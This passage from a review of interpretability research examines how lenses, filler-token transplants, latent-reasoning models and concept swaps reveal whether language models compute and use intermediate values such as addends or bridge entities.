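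A more informative test is whether anything besides the answer token depends on the concept. "Coming" depended on the planned rhyme "fight", and "an" depended on "accountant". For early answers, Zahedi and colleagues propose swapping the answer at the question and checking whether the written reasoning changes or only the final answer. If the reasoning changed to support the new answer, the early answer would be shaping the text that leads up to it, as the planned rhyme did. If only the final answer changed, the model would be carrying the early answer forward without building its reasoning around it.

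Cox and colleagues came close to running this test. They added their answer direction to the vectors while the model wrote, and the model often changed its answer. In one case it supported the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The false claims suggest that the answer direction can shape the reasoning. But they added the direction at every token, including the final answer, so they can't tell how much of the change in answers came from an early belief and how much from the direction's direct effect on the final answer.

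The same word can also have different roles at different positions. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" was readable at "Dallas" and again at the last token of the prompt. Swapping the state at the city token made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, but the same swap at the last token worked in at most 8%. On the Dallas question, replacing "Texas" with "California" at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". "Texas" was therefore an input to later computation at "Dallas" but behaved like a candidate for the output at the last token.

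Outputting a word now and storing it for later use seem to involve different directions in the residual stream. Researchers could make the last token output another country's capital by adding the logit lens's direction for that word from layer 7 on, but the J-lens's direction worked reliably only from layer 28. The J-lens's direction made later tokens treat France as Japan in 73% of cases, compared with 2% for the logit lens's direction at the same layer. The two directions for a word were nearly perpendicular at layer 8 and became similar only near the top layers. In principle, a word stored for later use could therefore look different from one the model is about to output. The early answers don't clearly show this difference, since both lenses found them at similar rates and within a layer or two of each other.

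Changing the question can separate the concept from the answer, but only if the question comes before the cell. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that at "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves many facts before it has any information about which ones it will need. Finding "basketball" there under several later questions would therefore reveal nothing new.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 a question before giving it a passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the passage. When they asked for the next word, none appeared, although the model still chose an adjective. The concept was readable only when it was also the answer, which is consistent with both a stored result and early convergence to the output. The line-counting experiment avoids this ambiguity because the numbers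 still appeared for a question that required the count but had a letter as its answer.

We can change the Canberra question in the same way. If the model had to give the first letter of the capital, the answer would be "C" and "Canberra" would be an intermediate step, so a reading of "Canberra" could no longer reflect convergence to the answer. If the question instead asked for the country's language and "Canberra" still ranked first, the reading would more likely reflect an association with Australia.

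## What is held at positions where no reasoning is written?

When a model writes out its reasoning, an intermediate value is often also the next word, so a reading just before it may only show what the model is about to write. Filler tokens remove this overlap. In the question about tungsten and carbon, a 74 read at a dot is neither the next token nor the answer. Researchers have also trained models to do part of their reasoning in vectors that never become words, and the same question applies to those vectors.

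### How filler tokens came to matter

It was not obvious that models could use filler. Brauer and colleagues recount that in 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with periods and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only if their training includes reasoning steps that can run in parallel. The same year, Goyal and colleagues found that special pause tokens helped when used in pretraining but gave mixed results when added only in fine-tuning.

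Ryan Greenblatt then found in 2025 and 2026 that recent commercial models benefit from filler without any such training. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens. Outside researchers cannot read the vectors of these commercial models, so Brauer and colleagues studied two open ones, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

They used four tasks, each with a known intermediate:

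| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54%, 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

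Kimi K2 got easier equations, so the two models' figures for that task are not comparable. DeepSeek V3's net gain on two-fact addition was only three points. Filler changed about 9% of the model's answers from wrong to right, so it must also have changed roughly 6% from right to wrong.

Dots, counting sequences and the alphabet all helped about equally, while scrambled sequences did about 10 points worse on one-fact addition. Accuracy stopped rising when the filler was long and eventually fell. Filler placed before the question did not help. The model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model that its developer trained to reason in writing, produced the requested filler in 71% of attempts on the equations. In those attempts, its accuracy was 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 29% without filler.

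Filler adds positions but no layers, so these gains cannot come from a longer chain of computation. The large gain on the equations is therefore a little surprising, because each step in solving them depends on the one before. Apparently the model could already fit the chain into its layers in some cases, and the extra positions made it succeed more often.

### A gain in accuracy is not enough

An accuracy gain from filler tokens does not show that the model reasons about the question at those positions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 17 types of filler on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. In four-digit multiplication without worked examples, filler still improved accuracy when they blocked it from attending to anything before it, which meant the filler positions could not hold information about the question. They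 suggest that filler may help by changing how attention is distributed or by moving the answer to a later position.

The type of filler also mattered in ways that extra room for computation does not easily explain. The types that reduced accuracy most without worked examples helped most with five or ten examples. In another model, Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours reduced multiplication accuracy to nearly zero because the model wrote long replies instead of using the required answer format.

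Baherwani and colleagues also found that animal names used as filler helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code more than Fibonacci numbers did. They then copied the vectors at the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying from layer 70 of 94 onward made the answers worse. They point out that early vectors may steer later computation without containing any intermediate result. The experiment shows that the content of the filler's vectors matters, but it doesn't show that this content is a step of the calculation.

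To show that, researchers have to find values specific to the question at the filler positions and then change them, and Brauer and colleagues do both.

### The route from the question to the answer

In DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gives 70 to 90% of its attention to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler dots, its attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. Adding them reduces this to 3 to 4% at the same layer, where the filler receives 13% of the attention with ten dots and 18% with a hundred.

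The filler positions give 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions give about 20% to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues interpret this as a relay in which information passes from the question to the filler and then to the answer position.

Attention alone is weak evidence for this relay. Attention weights at a position always add up to one, so new positions can take a share even if they hold nothing useful. Models are also known to direct spare attention to uninformative tokens. The attention pattern shows that information could travel through the filler, but we need other evidence to know what the filler carries.

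### Where the addends and the sum appear

For two-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues measured how often the logit lens's top-ranked number at each cell was the first addend, the second addend or the sum (74, 6 and 80 in the running example).

With ten dots, the first addend is most readable at the start of the filler region, the second further along, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. On questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first addend was most readable at the label "Filler:", right before the dots, where it ranked first in 79% of cases at layer 50 of 60. The second addend was most readable at one of the dots, where it ranked first in 58% of cases at layer 51. The sum was most readable at the answer position, where it ranked first in 89% of cases at layer 59. The same pattern appeared with more dots, with counting filler and in Kimi K2.

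A J-lens gave the same best cells, with percentages within two points of the other lens's. This shows that the choice between these lenses makes little difference to the late readings. It is a weaker check than it seems, because the two lenses tend to agree in late layers and can hardly differ at layer 59.

The addends are intermediates, and they appear at positions where the next token is filler. The sum is most readable in the last layers at the one position where it is the next token, as expected if the model is converging to its output. The same map therefore shows both intermediates and convergence to the output, at different positions and depths.

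When the model gets the sum wrong, the addends remain readable but the correct sum is almost absent. With ten dots, the correct sum was among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers in 22% of correctly answered questions and 2% of wrongly answered ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11% and 0.7%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that when it answers wrongly, the model retrieves the facts but fails to add them.

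The addends' presence is good evidence that retrieval succeeded. The missing sum is less informative, because the researchers searched for the correct sum when the model was about to output a different number. If the late layers converge to the output, the correct sum should disappear from them whenever the answer is wrong, whatever caused the mistake. It would help to know whether the wrong number appears there instead.

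Not every mistake follows this pattern. When the task was to name a letter of a capital city, the city was found less often when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly (48% versus 58% in DeepSeek V3, and 42% versus 58% in Kimi K2). In some of the incorrect cases, the model probably never retrieved the city.

### Why a pooled score hides the difference

Brauer and colleagues' decoding pipeline pools the readings from the whole filler region into one ranked list per question, which a language model can interpret. The pipeline needs no training and no knowledge of the correct values.

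The pipeline works well for discovering what a model might be computing. Without the interpreting model, the intermediate was among the top two numbers in 85% of one-fact questions and 82% of the equations for DeepSeek V3. For letter questions, the intermediate is a city or an element, and its name or part of it was among the top two words in 67% of cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the interpreter, this rose to 93%. The letter questions are useful because the answer is a single letter, so a reading of the name cannot be an early version of the answer.

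But a pooled list no longer shows where each value came from. On two-fact addition with ten dots, both addends were in DeepSeek V3's top two in 34% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 72% and 82%. A higher score therefore doesn't indicate more successful reasoning. Brauer and colleagues attribute the difference to the sum, which also ranks high in correct answers and takes a place that an addend would otherwise have.

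Other kinds of content can also take the top place. When the pipeline missed the fact in one-fact addition, its top number was the other addend, which is given in the prompt, in 39 to 69% of the misses, depending on the filler. The sum came first in another 16 to 29%. The list can therefore contain an intermediate, a number repeated from the prompt and the coming answer, without distinguishing them. The map records the position and layer of each reading, so a researcher can check what the next token was and how close the reading was to the output.

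### Values computed from the prompt

In two-fact addition, a reading of 74 might reflect an association with "tungsten" that the model doesn't use. The equations make this explanation much less likely because they use nonsense names and random numbers. In one example, the variable "bec" is 50, and the model has to double it to get 100 and subtract 21 to get 79, the value of the variable "cad". It then has to double 79 to get 158 and subtract 29 to get 129. Nothing the model learned in training links the name "cad" to 79.

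The pipeline ranked the intermediate value corresponding to 79 first or second in 82% of correctly answered equations, and the one corresponding to 158 in 61%. The answer was in the top two in 22%. The starting value, 50 in this example, was in the top two in only 2%, although an echo of the prompt would have favoured it because the prompt states it. The pipeline skips the first half of the layers, where the starting value may have been more visible.

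This is some of the best observational evidence that filler positions hold intermediate values. It does not yet show that the answer position reads them from those positions, since the model could recompute them at the answer position.

### Transplanting the filler

At each layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream at every position and stores them in the KV cache. Attention gives later positions access to earlier ones only through these vectors. The keys help determine how much a later position attends to each earlier one, and the later position then receives a mixture of the values. Brauer and colleagues took the keys and values at the filler positions from the run on one question, the donor, and put them into the run on another, the target, leaving the target's own question in place.

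The one-fact addition test used 500 pairs of questions with the same stated addend but different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the target's possible next tokens. The equation test used 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but different middle values, and the donor's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15. If the filler held only information that helps with the task in general, the donor's specific answer should not have risen so far.

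They then tested whether the positions where the lens shows an addend are the ones that affect the answer. They used 50 dots in DeepSeek V3, which gives 53 filler positions, and marked each position where, at some layer, the addend was the top number in more than 15% of correct answers. They paired questions that shared one addend and differed in the other. The donor question might be iron plus carbon, and the target question tungsten plus carbon.

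| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Gain in rank of the donor's answer | Target gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

For the first addend, the 12 marked positions recover 93% of the effect of the whole region, while the other 41 have little effect. The separate gains do not add up to the total because the effects of the changes are not additive. The difference between marked and unmarked positions is strong evidence that the lens identifies positions the model uses, whether or not it translates the vectors accurately.

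Moving the whole filler region from the donor to the target raised the donor's answer from rank 88 to rank 18, but the model gave that answer in only 7.4% of cases. In one-fact addition with 100 dots, it did so in 13% of cases, or 22% when it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question wrongly. The answer position can still attend to the target's question, so it can retrieve the original fact again. The filler therefore contributes to the answer, but it is not the only source and may not be the main one.

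The transplants also changed the target's answer to some third answer more often than to the donor's. On the equations, 35% of the target's answers changed, but only 6% changed to the donor's. A rise in the rank of the donor's answer still supports the claim that the filler carries the donor's content, because random damage would not consistently favour that answer.

The design also can't distinguish replacing the first addend from copying the donor's finished sum, because donor and target share the second addend and both explanations therefore predict the same answer. A donor that differed in both addends would separate them. The existing results give some indication, since the sum is readable mainly at the end of the filler, and those positions are probably among the 41 that had little effect. If so, the model mostly uses the addends from the filler, and the sum at the last dots is closer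 to an early version of the output than to a stored result.

### The same calculation with and without words

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. They mapped where DeepSeek V3 represents each value in 500 examples without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written steps. The written steps followed a fixed format so that each value would fall at about the same position in every example.

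Without filler, the whole chain of values appears at the answer position, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With dots as filler, the values appear in the same order through the layers but are spread across many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

The filler readings therefore look more like the model's ordinary silent calculation, spread over more positions, than like written reasoning with the words removed. We would expect this from the timing constraint, because a dot, unlike a written number, carries no value back to the first layer.

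A reading of 79 could reflect only output convergence just before the model writes "79", but not at a dot. Even if a lens found the value equally often in both settings, the readings would need different interpretations.

Brauer and colleagues call the comparison a visual summary of a single task and do not claim that the two conditions involve different algorithms. They chose tasks whose intermediates have simple names, and no one had trained the models to hide their calculations. The logit lens could miss an intention, a probability distribution or a calculation in the attention pattern. Most of the analysis used compressed versions of the models.

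### Models that reason in latent steps

Some models are designed to pass more than a token back to the first layer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how this works in a method called Coconut. At a reasoning position, the model takes the vector from its last layer and uses it as the input at the next position, where the embedding of a word would normally go. Each of these vectors is called a *latent thought*. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the process as

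h_t = F(E(x), e_1, …, e_t)

e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here E(x) stands for the embeddings of the prompt, F for the transformer, and h_t for the last-layer vector at step t. The function g either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned map to it. After a fixed number of steps, the model writes its answer in words.

Unlike a dot, a latent step sends the content of its last layer through every layer again, so additional steps allow a longer chain of computation. It also has no next word to converge to, because its last vector becomes the next step's input instead of being converted into a token. If a lens shows a number there, the next step receives that number, though it may not use it.

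CODI is another such method and usually has six latent steps. During training, the same model learns to solve problems both with written reasoning and with latent steps. The training rewards correct answers and pushes the vectors just before the answer to match in the two conditions. The objective does not require each latent step to hold the corresponding written step.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether CODI nevertheless works this way. They trained small transformers with three layers on a task with known intermediates. The first value s_1 is the first input x_1, and each later value is

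s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 7, 9 and 3, the values are 7, 14 and 43. The intermediate is 14 and the answer is 43.

The intermediate, 14 in the example, was readable with the logit lens at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The last input, 3, was readable only at the answer position, which attended to it directly. The model apparently prepares 14 in the latent steps and combines it with 3 at the end. Since the latent steps lack an input that the answer depends on, the 14 read there cannot be the result of convergence to the answer, 43.

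Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input and copied vectors from a correct run into the corrupted one. Copying at the marker before the latent steps restored accuracy to 100%. Accuracy was around 80% when they copied at the first step, around 70% at the second, and zero at later steps, although the intermediate was readable throughout. They conclude that the important computation happens early.

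That seems right, but the zeros do not prove the later steps are useless. Each step depends on the ones before it, so repairing an early step also corrects the later ones, while repairing a late step leaves incorrect values at the earlier ones. When Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one of these sources at a time, the third and fourth steps could still supply most of what it needed.

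### Longer chains and shortcuts

The latent steps also held both intermediates when the task required one more calculation. With four or more calculations, only the last one or two intermediates were reliably readable, even in chains of 31. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps did not make the others appear.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each calculation keeps. If an input shares a factor with 50, several earlier values lead to the same result. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the information about earlier inputs is lost. An input drawn at random from 1 to 49 has a 20/49 chance of sharing no factor with 50. The chance that none of the last three calculations loses information is therefore

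(20/49)³ ≈ 0.07

A model can often get the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest, so there is little need to compute the full chain. Replacing 50 with a prime number such as 41 ensures that no calculation loses information. After this change, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result disappeared from the latent steps.

The same pattern appeared in a different task where the researchers could directly control how much information each step kept. This supports their explanation, though only in small models on artificial problems. The pattern also means that a readable intermediate result just before the answer does not show that the model worked through all the earlier ones.

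### Do the steps alternate between storing and computing?

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) claims more specifically that CODI's even-numbered steps store numbers and its odd-numbered steps operate on them. The evidence comes from attention, trained probes and interventions. If this is correct, readings at even steps would be scratchpad content in the sense used here.

Independent work has found parts of the pattern. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2* used a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with CODI and found that tuned lenses detected answers most often at steps 2 and 4, whether it counted only the top token or the top ten. A probe trained to distinguish intermediate from final answers responded most strongly at steps 3 and 5. However, the post says in one place that the lens detected the intermediate answer and in another that it detected the final answer. This difference is crucial for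 deciding whether the even steps store intermediate answers. A tuned lens may also show the final answer early because of how it is trained.

In *neverix's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, neverix reproduced a similar attention pattern and pointed out that both analyses averaged attention over all heads and layers. An average can show that a step reads from certain numbers, but not which heads or layers read them or what the model does with them. neverix also expects the most attended tokens to match the numbers in the calculation this closely only in simple arithmetic.

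Aswal and colleagues provide the most direct challenge. They trained versions of GPT-2 on grade-school maths problems and compared the lens readings at latent steps with the intermediate results in written solutions. The alternating pattern also appeared in Coconut and in a GPT-2 model that had learned only written reasoning. It therefore cannot be specific to CODI's training, and may come from learning to write solutions or from how the researchers took the readings.

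Another control replaced the latent thoughts with tokens that were learned in training but otherwise close to filler, so no vector returned to the first layer. This control's readings matched a correct intermediate more often than CODI's did. The latent steps also did not follow the order of the written solution. In every model, their positions matched those of the corresponding written steps much less well further along.

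Models without CODI's training produce similar readings, so finding intermediates at alternating steps is weak evidence for a special cycle of storage and computation. These controls do not rule out that CODI stores something.

### When the latent steps are unnecessary

A model may also compute its answer before the latent steps begin. Aswal and colleagues tested this by removing the steps after training. On questions about paths through a graph, Coconut's accuracy was 98.0% with the steps and 97.8% without them, and CODI's was 80.0% with or without them. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) found that changing the number of available latent steps almost never changed either model's predictions on logical questions.

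This does not quite establish early commitment. A model could use the steps when they are present and find another route when they are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore left the steps in place, ran the model on a question with a different answer, and copied in individual vectors from the original question. They measured recovery as

1 − D(original, copied) / D(original, different)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one output distribution is from another. A value of 1 means that the copy fully restored the original output, and zero means that it had no effect. On the graph questions, copying the latent steps recovered nothing, while copying the prompt recovered much of the output. In this task, the models apparently take the answer from the prompt and do not use the latent steps.

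The results were different on maths problems, where removing the steps reduced CODI's accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6% and Coconut's from 35.7% to 7.7%. Some of this loss may come from giving the models an input format they had not been trained on, but the copying experiment also suggests that the steps matter. Copying individual steps had small effects, but in both models copying all of them together restored the original output better than copying the prompt did.

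Even in maths, the latent steps did not always help. Removing them from a version of Coconut whose training stages came in a partly random order raised its score from 30.8% to 39.1%. Copying those steps together still strongly affected its output, so the model was using them, apparently to its disadvantage.

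## Is the concept used on the way to the answer, or only present?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by changing the concept inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match. The filler transplants did this by copying stored vectors from one question to another. A swap is more selective because it replaces one concept with another and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Much of this work uses questions that require two facts, since these have a known intermediate that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

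### Two-step questions before the Jacobian lens

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then retrieve his mother's name, Lula. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They asked whether the model recalls Stevie Wonder when the prompt describes him without naming him, and whether stronger recall makes the model rely more on what it has learned about him.

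The recall score is the log-probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the last token of the description, "the singer of 'Superstition'". In about 70% of cases, the score was higher for the original prompt than for an altered prompt that no longer described him, such as one about the singer of "Thriller" or a plagiarist of "Superstition". Chance would give 50%.

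Some of this recall may be convergence to the local next token. In the 7B model, the rate for changed songs peaked at 71% in layer 31, the last of 32 layers counting from zero. The score there is the log-probability that the model would write the singer's name next, and a text could well continue with the name after describing him. When Yang and colleagues changed the relation instead ("plagiarist" for "singer"), the rate peaked at 63% in layer 20, where this explanation is less likely.

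To test whether the model uses the concept, Yang and colleagues changed the model's internal state to raise the recall score, then checked whether its predictions for the two-step prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. If the two effects were independent, they would occur together in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so these rounded averages don't show that use was more common where recall was stronger.

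Recall of the concept improved with model size, but its use stayed about the same. Results also varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, the evidence for two-step reasoning was strong, and the effects occurred in more than 80% of cases.

Biran and colleagues, who found that intermediates often form too late, also compared how often they could decode the intermediate when the model answered correctly and when it answered wrongly. They decoded it with Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. They first removed questions that the model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". The wrong answers came only from questions where the model knew both facts separately.

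| Model | Intermediate decoded, right answers | Intermediate decoded, wrong answers | Correct final answer decoded, right answers | Correct final answer decoded, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

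In three of the six models, the intermediate was about as readable when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. Finding John Lennon in those models therefore barely helps predict whether they will answer Yoko Ono. The scores count a success at any layer, so they could miss differences in how strongly or how early the intermediate appears. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes this and related work as showing that higher layers often fail to use an intermediate that the model has correctly retrieved.

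### How a swap works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses a concept by swapping two J-lens vectors, the directions that the Jacobian lens assigns to individual tokens. Suppose v_s is the direction for "spider", v_t is the direction for "ant", and h is the residual stream at some cell. The swap has three steps.

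1. Find the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. With V for the matrix whose columns are the two directions and V⁺ for its pseudoinverse, these amounts are c = V⁺h.
2. Exchange the two amounts to get c'.
3. Replace h with h + V(c' − c).

With c_s and c_t for the original amounts of "spider" and "ant", the new vector is

h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

For example, if h contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", the swap removes 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 units of "ant". The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same. The pseudoinverse is necessary because related words have similar directions, so measuring each amount separately would count the shared part twice.

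Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every token position, it answered 6, the number of legs an ant has. This result is more informative than the earlier swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby", after which the model said "Rugby". If the "spider" direction only made the model more likely to say "spider", the swap should have made it say "ant".

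They repeated this swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the intermediate. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps along the logit lens's or tuned lens's directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes these two lenses as mainly decoding tools with little use for interventions. That may be slightly overstated, since removing their directions still changed the output about half as much as removing the J-lens's directions.

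Swaps also worked on a choice between two actions. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, along with whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its last choice or switch, replying with one letter. Only the suitable strategy ranked high in the J-lens at the period ending the prompt's last sentence. Swapping the strategies between the two versions of the prompt reversed the model's choice in both directions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, finds this case particularly convincing because the model has no obvious need to represent a strategy at the period to predict the next token.

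Another example is less clear. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The English word might be an intermediate that the model translates, but it has the same meaning as the answer, so it could also be an early version of the output.

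### What a failed swap means

A swap can fail even if the model uses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found this when they tested whether the same direction works across different questions. When they replaced the "France" direction with the "China" direction in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model gave China's instead. They then ran 192 swaps on countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength.

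Success depended strongly on the category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, and none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps failed mainly where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, because the formula barely changes the vector when c_s is hardly larger than c_t. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the residual stream aligned with the concept's direction before the swap, and this predicted success well.

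They suggest two explanations for the failures with numbers. The model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, the set of sparse combinations of J-lens vectors, or it may represent these integers along directions that differ from those of the corresponding number words. In either case, a failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the number. In the running example about tungsten and carbon, we could conclude little from a failed swap of 74 for another number unless 74 was strongly present along the direction that the swap changed.

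Long names cause a similar problem, because the J-lens has directions only for single tokens. Swapping the directions for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about a composer's nationality. Swapping directions for the whole names, obtained with the template lens, changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

### Does the intermediate's direction already contain the answer?

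A swap could also succeed because the directions for the concepts overlap with the directions for the answers. If the "spider" direction overlaps with the "8" direction, and the "ant" direction with the "6" direction, swapping the animals also partly swaps the numbers. The model could then output 6 without looking up how many legs an ant has.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a subtler version. Suppose the direction for "Paris" is roughly a general "Frenchness" direction plus a direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could compute both directions in parallel and add them to get "Paris", without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Replacing "France" with another country would still change the answer.

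Gurnee and colleagues address the objection by swapping either the intermediate or the answer over different ranges of layers and comparing the depths at which the swaps take effect. If swapping the intermediate worked only because its direction contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17%, presumably of the model's depth. They conclude that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

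This is good evidence, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the size of a swap depends on how much of the original concept is present. Before the model has computed 8, swapping 8 for 6 changes almost nothing. At the same layers, swapping "spider" for "ant" can make a large change, which would also add any 6 contained in the "ant" direction. The intermediate swap could therefore work earlier even if the objection were correct. Adding the "ant" and "6" directions at equal strength would be a fairer comparison.

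The review also reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, that gave evidence against the timing result. On some prompts, swapping the answer had about as much effect as swapping the intermediate. On the replication's set of two-step questions, answer swaps did better throughout. The reviewer still thinks the objection is probably wrong for Anthropic's results, and suggests that Qwen's results differ because the questions it could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may be related in the way described above.

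The replication may also have favored answer swaps over swaps of the intermediate. It measured the increase in the new answer's probability, which an answer swap in the late layers will raise however the model reached its original answer. A larger effect from answer swaps is evidence against an intermediate step mainly if it also appears in layers before the answer has formed. The timing result is therefore reasonably well supported for Sonnet 4.5, but we can't assume it holds for other models or easier questions.

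Replacing "France" with "China" provides further evidence that the model uses the concept to reach the answer. A "China" direction that simply contained "Beijing" would not also produce China's language and continent when the question asked for those. However, a general "Chineseness" direction combined with the type of answer requested could still explain the capital, language and continent answers.

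Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for intermediates without starting from the J-lens. For an intermediate such as China, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. Because the questions varied, the resulting vector should contain less of any one answer. They then split each vector into a part made of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained 10 to 15% of the vector's variance.

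On 90 two-step questions, swaps along the J-lens part gave the intended answer in 61% of trials, about the same as ordinary J-lens swaps (60%). Swaps along the much larger remainder worked in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the intermediate's J-space content at its original values. The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by causing later layers to recreate the J-space content. So a concept can take up a large part of a vector even though only a small part of the concept's representation affects the answer.

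### The order of steps in a calculation

Calculations provide a stronger test because they have several intermediates in a known order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose intermediates are 21 and 42 and whose answer is 49. At the last position, all three numbers became more readable together in the early middle layers and then separated. The number 21 reached the top of the ranking first, around layer 71 on the scale of 100, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. The size of the eight-layer gap is uncertain because they sampled only 25 layers, which makes the gap just two samples wide.

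The order matches the calculation, but it doesn't show that the model uses the numbers. To test this, they changed one value at a single layer l by adding

average h_l when the value is v − average h_l when the value is the true one

Both averages come from many prompts, and neither uses a lens. The researchers then measured how far the model's output moved toward the answer that follows from v. For instance, changing 21 to 25 should change the answer from 49 to 57.

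Changing the first intermediate value, 21, altered the answer only around layer 71. At later layers, the model has presumably already used 21 to compute 42, so the change comes too late. At earlier layers, it may still compute 21 from the original numbers and override the change. Changing the second intermediate value, 42, worked around layer 79, and changing the final value worked only in the last few layers.

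Each number therefore mattered in the same layers where the J-lens showed it reaching the top. A bias in the J-lens could not explain this match, because the experiment doesn't use the lens. This is some of the best evidence that a reading of an intermediate can identify a value the model uses, and roughly when the model uses it.

Swaps on the same problem in Sonnet 4.5 also provide the best evidence against the objection about hidden answers. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the probability of 70 rose sharply, as expected from 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133 rose instead, as expected from 63 × 2 + 7. If the 63 direction worked by containing a finished answer, it should have pushed the model toward the same answer both times.

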